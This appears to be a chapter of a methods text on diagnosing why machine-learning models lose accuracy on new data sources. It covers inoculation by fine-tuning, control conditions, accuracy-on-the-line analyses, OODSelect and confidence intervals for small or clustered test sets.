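Computer graphics allow a cleaner test of rotation. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each, so guessing would give 50%. Five image classifiers each got at least 50 of the upright objects right, but the best got only 70.1% of the rotated ones right. People with unlimited time got 98.9%. Among the vision-language models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, but the GPT-4 and Claude models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

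Only the pose differs between the two conditions, so rotation must be the cause of the classifiers' errors. The size of the drop is less informative, because almost half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the rest, the best classifier scored 82%. EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of randomly chosen poses, so a random rotation probably lowers accuracy by far less than 30 points.

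Sometimes two factors have to vary separately. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) measured how accurately two versions of the vision-language model LLaVA estimated the angle of a lizard on a chessboard. After the models were trained on pictures in which only the lizard turned, their average error on similar pictures was below 2 degrees. It rose to about 80 degrees when only the chessboard turned and to about 85 when both did. The accurate estimates had depended on a still background, and a test that turned only the lizard could not have revealed this.

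### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Edited test items show what a model gets wrong, but not whether different training data would help. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a test for this that starts by dividing a challenge set into a small training part and a test part.

1. Train the model on the original data, and score it on the original test set and the challenge test part.
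2. Continue training on a few challenge examples, until the score on the original development set has not improved for five passes.
3. Score the model on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, though real results may fall in between.

| Outcome | Original score | Challenge score | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
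| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model family has a basic weakness |
| 3 | Falls | May or may not rise | The challenge data conflicts with the original data |

They applied the test to six challenge sets. Five are "stress tests" for natural language inference, which Naik and colleagues generated automatically in 2018. The sixth is Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang made in 2017 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives results for the inference model ESIM on the stress tests and the question-answering model BiDAF on Adversarial SQuAD. A second model for each task behaved similarly.

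| Challenge set | What is difficult about it | Effect of inoculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | 1 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words, such as "ordets" | Little change | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | 2 |
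| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | 100 examples close the whole gap, but the original score falls substantially | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples close over 60% of the gap, but the original score falls by about 7% | 3 |

The first two results are striking because the hundred examples amount to less than 0.03% of the original training data. The reported challenge scores are slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues each time chose the learning rate that gave the best one.

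The evidence for a basic weakness is less convincing. On length mismatch, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did no better, which suggests that the problem isn't only how the model represents whole words. But the experiments used at most 1,000 challenge examples, and the model might still learn from a much larger set, such as 100,000.

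The same problem affects a training experiment on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's pictures, and accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. They took these modest gains as further evidence that ObjectNet is difficult because of its varied poses and backgrounds. However, retraining the last layer only changes how the network combines its existing features. If none of those features help it recognize a teapot seen from above, retraining that layer on more pictures of teapots can't add one that does, though training the whole network might.

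### From a quick fix to a gap in the training data

It is tempting to conclude that if a few examples fix a problem, the original training data must have lacked them. This inference needs five premises:

- The challenge score rises and the original score holds.
- The rise comes from the phenomenon in the added examples, and not from extra training or something else they have in common.
- The model has learned to handle the phenomenon in general, and not a trick that works only on this challenge set.
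- A hundred examples are too few to teach a new ability, so the model only needed to see how an existing one applies.
- The phenomenon was in fact rare or absent in the original training data.

Inoculation measures only the scores. Counting can settle whether the phenomenon was rare, but the other premises need separate evidence.

The numerical set shows how the inference can fail. ESIM seemed to learn arithmetic reasoning from 100 examples, which Liu and colleagues found hard to believe. They discovered that three rules, applied in order, give the correct answer for 82% of the set's 7,596 pairs without comparing any numbers:

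| Rule | Pairs it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

A hundred examples are enough for a model to learn rules like these. The rules don't hold in MultiNLI, which would explain why the original score fell. Liu and colleagues therefore treat such a fall as a sign that a challenge set tests only a narrow aspect of the phenomenon it targets.

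A trick isn't always detectable in this way, though. MultiNLI's writers had no reason to end a sentence with "and true is true", so a model can learn to ignore the phrase without lowering its original score. The negation set has the same flaw. The "not" in "and false is not true" never affects the answer, so a model can close the gap by ignoring the whole phrase and still get "The shop is not closed" wrong. The result suggests that the training data contained too few pairs in which "not" is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the model can now interpret a "not" that affects the answer.

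A team can check whether an inoculated model has only learned a trick by testing it on the same phenomenon in another form. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, did this for Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last, so a model could learn to skip it. They made a second version with the sentences of each passage in random order. Inoculation on 700 examples raised a small ELECTRA model's exact-match score by 11.0 points on the usual version but only 5.4 on the shuffled one. About half of the gain therefore seems to depend on the position of the misleading sentence. The paper describes no held-out part of the challenge set, so both gains may partly come from memorized answers.

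A fall in the original score can have a simpler cause than conflicting phenomena. Gupta and colleagues inoculated their RoBERTa model with 100 edited hypotheses. Accuracy on edits that flip the answer rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. They suspect that the model relies on artifacts that differ between the two kinds of data. But their edits left out neutral pairs, which the ordinary test set includes, so inoculation may have taught the model to stop answering "neutral". Accuracy on unedited non-neutral pairs fell by less than a point, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because inoculation with altered tables lowered accuracy on unedited non-neutral pairs by 6 points.

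### Questions for a newspaper parser

An older experiment with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, supports the inference better. For years, researchers trained English parsers mainly on about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their structure marked. Few of these sentences are questions, which have their own word order. In "What did the company sell?", the thing sold comes first instead of after the verb.

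Judge, Cahill and van Genabith (2006) built *QuestionBank*, a treebank of 4,000 questions, and added questions from it to the newspaper training data. The parser's F1 score for identifying phrases in held-out questions rose by almost 11 points to 89.75, and its score on newspaper text did not fall. Questions really were rare in the original data, and a parser has to produce the structure of the entire sentence, which is harder to do with a shortcut than choosing among three labels.

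The amount of extra data is unlikely to explain the gain, since even all 4,000 questions would enlarge the training set by only a tenth. But the added questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so some of the gain may come from familiar topics, stock phrases such as "What is the capital of", or the annotators' conventions. Adding statements on the same topics, marked by the same annotators, in place of the questions would show how much of the gain comes from these similarities.

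### A control for the added data

A control adds the same number of examples without the phenomenon. These should come from the same source as the examples with it, have the same balance of labels and be used in the same training procedure. In a hypothetical example, a team suspects that its natural language inference model fails on a new source because the training data lacked negation. The team trains four versions of the model and tests each on new pairs from that source.

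| 100 examples added to training | Accuracy on negated pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 78% |
| Old source, without negation | 41% | 78% |
| New source, without negation | 55% | 83% |
| New source, with negation | 70% | 82% |

Comparing the first and last rows alone would overstate the effect of negation, because only 15 of the 30 points between them come from adding negated examples. The other 15 also appear when the added examples contain no negation, so they come from something else about the new source, such as its style or labelling standard. Extra training on the old source makes hardly any difference.

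The team should train each version several times with different random seeds and different samples of added examples, because chance alone can change how a model handles a phenomenon, as it did with the 100 BERT models on HANS. A fifth version, trained on sentences from the old source edited to include negation, would test the suspected cause without introducing the new source. Liu and colleagues report no control with an equal number of other examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of each gain came from the phenomenon.

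### Examples in the prompt

With large models, a team can put the added examples into the prompt instead of training on them. This is quick, but a few solved examples also show the model which answers are allowed and how to format them. The team therefore needs to compare the results with those from a prompt with no examples and a prompt with the same number of examples that lack the phenomenon.

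*Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) used a related pair of controls to separate what a vision-language model already knew from what it learned from the prompt. The model had to classify cropped pictures of objects, given the class names and five example pictures per class. One control gave it only the names. The other gave it the same example pictures but replaced the names with arbitrary group labels, so the model could not draw on what it knew about the names.

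On four datasets with closely related classes, the class names alone gave almost the same accuracy as names and pictures together. With the names hidden, accuracy was about as high or higher, so the pictures were sufficient too. They added little to the names because the model already knew the classes. Comparing only the first two conditions could wrongly suggest that the model can't learn much from the pictures. On LIVECell, a collection of microscope images of cells, the names alone gave results close to chance, and the model did learn from the five pictures.

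A successful prompt shows what a trained model can do when given the right information, but it is poor evidence of a gap in the pretraining data. A model may have seen thousands of negated sentences during pretraining and still need an example in the prompt to apply what it learned to a new task.

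## What comparing many models and test sets adds

Changing the data can show why one classifier fails on forum posts, but not whether its 14-point drop is unusual. To find that out, the team has to score many models on the same two test sets. If every classifier trained on the same articles loses about 14 points, the cause is probably in the data. If the others lose only eight, the cause is something specific to this model.

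Ranking models by their drop or by their out-of-domain score can mislead. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of two models. The first scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the new one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the new set but drops 14 points instead of five. To judge the second model fairly, we need to know what a model with 90% accuracy on the original set normally scores on the new one.

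### The line and the distance from it

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on data from the same source, varying their design, settings and amount of training data. They plotted each model as a point, with in-domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-domain accuracy on the vertical axis. For many pairs of datasets, the points lie close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

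The points fit a line best on a stretched scale, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and each further point is harder to gain near the top. Miller and colleagues use the probit scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), the z at which this share equals p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has 1, 97.7% has 2 and 99.9% has about 3. The line is

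Φ⁻¹(expected out-of-domain accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + b

where a and b come from fitting the line to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues, who use the similar logit scale, call a model's distance from the line its effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual out-of-domain accuracy − expected out-of-domain accuracy

In an invented example, the line for news and forum posts has a = 0.8 and b = −0.35. The news classifier's 92% has a probit of 1.41, so its expected probit on forum posts is 0.8 × 1.41 − 0.35 = 0.77, which corresponds to 78%. The table compares this classifier with two other models.

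| Model | News | Forum, expected | Forum, actual | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classifier | 92 | 78.0 | 78 | 14 | 0 |
| Model B | 88 | 72.2 | 77 | 11 | +4.8 |
| Model C | 96 | 85.3 | 81 | 15 | −4.3 |

The news classifier's drop is normal for a model with its accuracy. Model C is the best choice for the forum, although it does worse there than we would expect from its news score.

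High effective robustness alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer a model. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. On short video sequences, where a network has to be right on the hardest of several similar frames, these networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. But for ResNet-50, a common design, the training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set, which in turn lowered the accuracy the line predicts for the video frames.

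A model's position on the line doesn't reveal the cause of a drop either. If forum posts are harder for any classifier, all the models lose accuracy together. The same happens if the models all learned the lawsuit shortcut from the same articles.

### Where the line held

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. The table shows how closely the points fit the line on the probit scale, as measured by R².

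| Training source | Out-of-domain test set | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

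On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it only along the line. This extends the straight-line pattern of the ImageNet replication to quite different shifts, but not to all of them. Miller and colleagues count the wildlife photographs among the shifts that follow the pattern, but the fit is loose for models trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital it hasn't seen, there was no clear line. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

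A simple mathematical model suggests why lines appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights w, scaled to length 1, is right with probability Φ(w·μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is w·μ/σ. In the new dataset the centres move to αμ + βΔ and its mirror image, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

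(α/γ) · (w·μ/σ) + β(w·Δ)/(γσ)

The first term is the in-domain probit multiplied by the same constant for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is tiny when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any w chosen independently of it. All the classifiers therefore fall near a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% in-domain accuracy (probit 2) would get about 91.9% on the new data (probit 1.4).

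The model also accounts for some exceptions. The second term can be large if the makers of the test set chose examples to make particular models fail. ImageNet-A, for instance, contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while stronger models improved steeply, so the points form a bent line. The model also requires the noise in the new data to have the same shape as in the old data. When Miller and colleagues replaced the random pixel noise with noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

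### Models trained on other data

Pretraining is another exception, since the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Among the more accurate ones, those above the line had mostly trained on far more data than ImageNet provides, but they were only about one to two points above it. More data was not enough by itself, since one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise notes that a larger training set drawn from the same distribution raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

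When models have different training data, it is also unclear which test set is in-domain. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10, as the out-of-domain set. The ImageNet networks were 3.9 points above the line on average when CIFAR-10 was the in-domain set, but the CIFAR-10 networks looked more robust when ImageNet was used instead. This happened because each group scored low on the test set it hadn't trained for, which lowered its expected out-of-domain score. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted out-of-domain accuracy from both in-domain scores together, which reduced the ImageNet networks' advantage to 0.6 points.

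Networks trained on neither dataset can also help separate the causes of a drop. Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no advantage on the original test set over its remake, CIFAR-10.2. These networks still lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 that had the same accuracy on the original test set. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual drop comes from fitting CIFAR-10 too closely and part from harder pictures in the remake.

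### When better in-domain means worse elsewhere

A shortcut like the lawsuit cue, which helps on news and misleads on the forum, could make the line slope downwards. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such slopes on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their earlier training. They then retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital.

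The in-domain scores of these models were close together, so the trend was hard to see. Teney and colleagues made it clearer by training 24,000 more models, which covered a wider range of scores. They trained these in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the group. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-domain accuracy and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes were no longer visible. The points formed a vertical strip because the models had similar in-domain scores but very different out-of-domain scores. The 100 BERT models tested on HANS also form such a strip. A study that keeps only the models with the best in-domain scores can also miss a trade-off, because it discards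 the models that could reveal it.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. In one, models sort abstracts of research papers from different periods into 172 subjects. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about natural data because its makers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test set. Teney and colleagues can't say how common inverse patterns are. They expect rising lines with mild shifts, vertical strips or falling lines with larger shifts, and uniformly low scores with extreme shifts, but they call this ordering informal.

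Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label. They added 50% label noise. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower out-of-domain accuracy. The slope was positive without the noise, or when networks had not fully fitted the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

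Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can't fit a wrong label using the features that really determine the label, so it memorises the example by giving weight to irrelevant features. This does little harm while those features behave as they did in training, but it causes errors when they change. More data doesn't necessarily help, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grows too. If 1% of labels are wrong, there are 10 among 1,000 examples and 1,000 among 100,000. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-domain accuracy and lowered out-of-domain accuracy. The researchers added both the noise and the misleading clue on purpose, and the noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, so these results show that the reversal can happen but not how often ordinary labelling errors cause it.

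### A falling line inside a rising one

A line can also rise overall even though better models do worse on one group of examples. In this invented case, three models classify the same new images.

| In-domain accuracy | On 77% of the new images | On the other 23% | On all new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 50 | 69.3 |
| 85 | 74 | 70 | 73.1 |
| 90 | 73 | 90 | 76.9 |

Overall accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy, although it falls on more than three quarters of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups without any labels for what the images have in common:

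1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the source.
2. Measure each model's in-domain accuracy.
3. Record which out-of-domain examples each model gets right.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-domain accuracy.
5. Recompute the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all in step 4. OODSelect instead gives each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

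correlation + λ(S − sum of all weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. For step 5, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose among its results and 20% for the final measurement.

Their most striking result concerns chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 0.86 on the whole set. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the set, it was −0.60. (The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, which is still clearly negative.)

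Testing on new models largely addresses the concern that a search through so many subsets is bound to find something. If the search had only exploited accidental errors by the models it used, the negative correlation should have vanished on the new ones. Many of the new models had the same design as those used in the search, but the correlation was still negative, though weaker, when Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some families of networks and tested on others. They also compared the selected subsets with random ones and with the images that models most often misclassified. The table gives the correlations from their appendix.

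| Images in subset | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random subsets behave like the whole set, so taking fewer images doesn't cause the reversal. Choosing the hardest images produces a moderate negative correlation in some small subsets, but doesn't come close to OODSelect's result in large ones. The balance of labels doesn't explain the reversal either, since 39% of the selected images show no abnormality, compared with 38% of all images.

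Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to shortcuts, but these controls don't rule out wrong or inconsistent labels in the new collection. With two classes, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly matches only 10% of the wrong labels, while a model that classifies 80% correctly matches 20%. A search for images on which better models score worse would therefore select the mislabeled ones. Having specialists relabel a sample of the selected images would help separate the two explanations.

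The correlation also doesn't measure how much the models differ in accuracy. In the invented example it is −1 on the larger group, yet the model with the highest in-domain accuracy scores only two points lower on that group than the model with the lowest. The size of the affected group also varies between datasets. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below contained about half of the examples in a set of online comments, but only 6% in a set of sketches.

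### Seven test sets instead of one

Even a clear line describes only one pair of datasets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one out-of-domain set also does well on others. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested each fine-tuned model on seven other inference datasets. They removed the neutral pairs because datasets define "neutral" differently. This left two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

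| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general entailment) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS (word-overlap shortcuts) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (pairs written to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (misleading paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

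OPT drops 10 points on MultiNLI and 46 on PAWS, where it does no better than guessing. OLMo2 is 20 points ahead of OPT on PAWS, but a team that tested only on MultiNLI would have concluded that OPT transfers well, and slightly better than OLMo2. Some of these drops may come from harder data, since several of the test sets are challenge sets.

Scores on two out-of-domain sets can rise together because the model is getting better at the task in general. Boglioni and colleagues remove this effect with a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after accounting for a third. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradual changes to the pictures, larger models lost less accuracy. But in one model family, the partial correlation between size and out-of-domain accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for in-domain accuracy, so the larger models' advantage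 came from their higher in-domain accuracy rather than their size.

Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and scored every saved version on all the test sets. For each out-of-domain set, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from in-domain accuracy, then computed

residual = actual score − predicted score

Suppose that at one point a model's in-domain score predicts 75% on MultiNLI and 60% on HANS, but the model gets 78% and 57%. Its residuals, the actual scores minus the predicted ones, are +3 and −3 points. If a higher score than predicted on one set tends to come with a lower score than predicted on the other, the partial correlation between the two sets, controlling for in-domain score, is negative.

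The partial correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since each analysis combines only three runs and OPT's out-of-domain scores swung widely during training.

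The study is also narrow, covering one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 32 to 128 examples. Larger models, or the same ones trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, might behave more consistently. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. Their results are a good reason not to assume that success on one out-of-domain set carries over to another, but they don't show that it never does.

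### What one pair of scores can support

One model's score on one out-of-domain set supports a claim only about that model on that source. OPT's 86.0% shows that it handles MultiNLI's entailments and contradictions fairly well, but not that it has learned inference in general. Similarly, a large drop doesn't show that the model would fail on a third source, or that the training method is at fault, since another run or setting might have produced a much smaller drop.

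The team with the news classifier can learn more without labelling anything new by using the forum posts to test every version it trained during tuning. It should include the versions that did badly on the development set, because the best ones alone would have news scores too similar to show a trend. If forum scores rise with news scores along a line through 92% on news and 78% on the forum, the drop is typical of models trained on these articles, and choosing another version with the same news score is unlikely to help. If versions with about 92% on news range from 60% to 85% on the forum, the 14-point drop is specific to one version, and the team should find out what the better ones do differently. If forum scores fall as news scores rise, that would suggest that tuning on news is making the classifier worse on forum posts. To claim that the classifier works on new sources in general,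 the team would need labelled texts from several of them, such as customer reviews and analysts' reports as well as forum posts.

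## What a small test set can show

Labelling texts from a new source takes time and money, so out-of-domain test sets are often small. Two hundred items can be enough to show that a score has dropped. But a slice of such a set may contain only a few items, which limits what a team can conclude about the causes.

### The margin of error of a drop

Suppose a model with true accuracy p answers n items, drawn independently from one source. The standard error measures how much its observed accuracy typically varies from one such sample to the next:

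SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since nobody knows p, analysts usually put in the observed accuracy. The observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is then an approximate 95% confidence interval. For the difference between two independent test sets, the squared standard errors add up:

SE of the drop = √(SE_in² + SE_out²)

The inference model in the negation example got 90% of 2,000 in-domain pairs and 72% of 200 out-of-domain pairs right. The standard errors are 0.7 and 3.2 points, so the drop is 18 ± 6.4 points at 95% confidence. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole drop. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Ten times as many in-domain pairs would reduce the margin only to 6.2 points, while 200 more out-of-domain pairs would reduce it to 4.6.

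Two models tested on the same items can be compared more precisely. Suppose a second model, trained on the new source, gets 78% of the same 200 pairs right, which makes the target drop 6 points. The formula for independent sets gives a margin of 8.5 points, so the difference could be chance. But some pairs are hard for both models, and their difficulty cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this paired comparison:

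SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. If there are 16 pairs that only the second model gets right and 4 that only the first gets right, r is 0.74 and the margin shrinks to 4.3 points, so the target drop is distinguishable from zero.

This formula doesn't apply to a source drop, which compares one model's answers on two different sets of items. In-domain items have no counterparts in the other set, so differences in difficulty can't cancel out, and measuring a source drop usually takes more items than measuring a target drop of the same size. Experiments that edit test items can use pairing, since each edited item has an original.

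### Intervals for small counts

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the rule works on small sets. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. The supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with smaller sets.

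One reason is that the rule estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. When chance pushes that accuracy towards 0% or 100%, the estimated error shrinks and the interval narrows, even though the observed accuracy may be far from the true one. If a model gets 6 out of 6 items right, the interval is 100% ± 0. If it gets 2 out of 6 right, the interval runs from −4% to 71%. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals that include impossible values on real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions.

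The Wilson interval avoids them by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead. It contains every value θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed accuracy a. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends:

[a + z²/(2n) ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 25% to 58%. For 2 out of 6 it runs from 10% to 70%, and for 6 out of 6 from 61% to 100%. In an earlier example, the model got all four double negations wrong, which is compatible with a true accuracy on double negations of 0% to 49%.

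Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals as an alternative. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution after k right answers out of n, and the interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. For 12 right answers out of 30, it is almost the same as Wilson's interval. The Bayesian method extends easily to other quantities. To get an interval for the difference between two independent accuracies, the team draws a few thousand values from each distribution, subtracts them in pairs and cuts off the ends of the resulting differences. A similar method works for F1, which isn't a simple average.

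The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed items, is popular but doesn't solve the problem. If all six answers are right, every resample contains six right answers, and the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for a single accuracy. For two models tested on the same items, Arawjo prefers a simpler interval to the Bayesian one of Bowyer and colleagues, because the simpler one performed better in the worst cases. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

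Miller recommends the ordinary normal formula, but mainly has large sets of questions in mind. The choice between that formula and Wilson's matters for the slices, but hardly matters for the 200 out-of-domain pairs, where the normal interval is 65.8% to 78.2% and Wilson's is 65.4% to 77.8%.

### From the drop to its causes

Negation accounted for an estimated 0.15 × 37.6 = 5.6 points of the drop. The accuracy difference of 37.6 points has a margin of error of 18.6 points, so negation's share ranges from 2.9 to 8.4 points. This range assumes that exactly 15% of pairs in the source are negated. Finding 30 negated pairs in a sample of 200 is compatible with a frequency of 11% to 21%, and allowing for that widens the range further.

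| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 18 points | 11.6 to 24.4 |
| Accuracy on negated pairs (12 of 30) | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Negation's share, frequency fixed | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.4 |
| Negation's share, frequency also uncertain | 5.6 points | 2.3 to 9.0 |
| Negation's share after correcting for length, frequencies fixed | 2.25 points | −0.8 to 5.3 |
| Accuracy on a slice with 2 right out of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |

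The drop is well established, but its causes are much less certain. Negated pairs are clearly harder for the model than other pairs, but negation could account for anywhere from a sixth to nearly half of the drop. When the team compares only pairs of similar length, it can't rule out that negation contributes nothing.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no effect. The length-corrected interval also includes a contribution of 5 points, which is more than a quarter of the drop.

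### Items that come in clusters

The formulas so far assume that each item is an independent draw, but test items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several posts from one discussion. If the model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so we learn less from ten questions about one passage than from ten questions about ten passages.

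Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every two items i and j in the same cluster:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster, and it is positive if the model tends to get those items right or wrong together. On DROP, a set of questions about passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, or about threefold. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of independent items, the DROP questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only a tenth.

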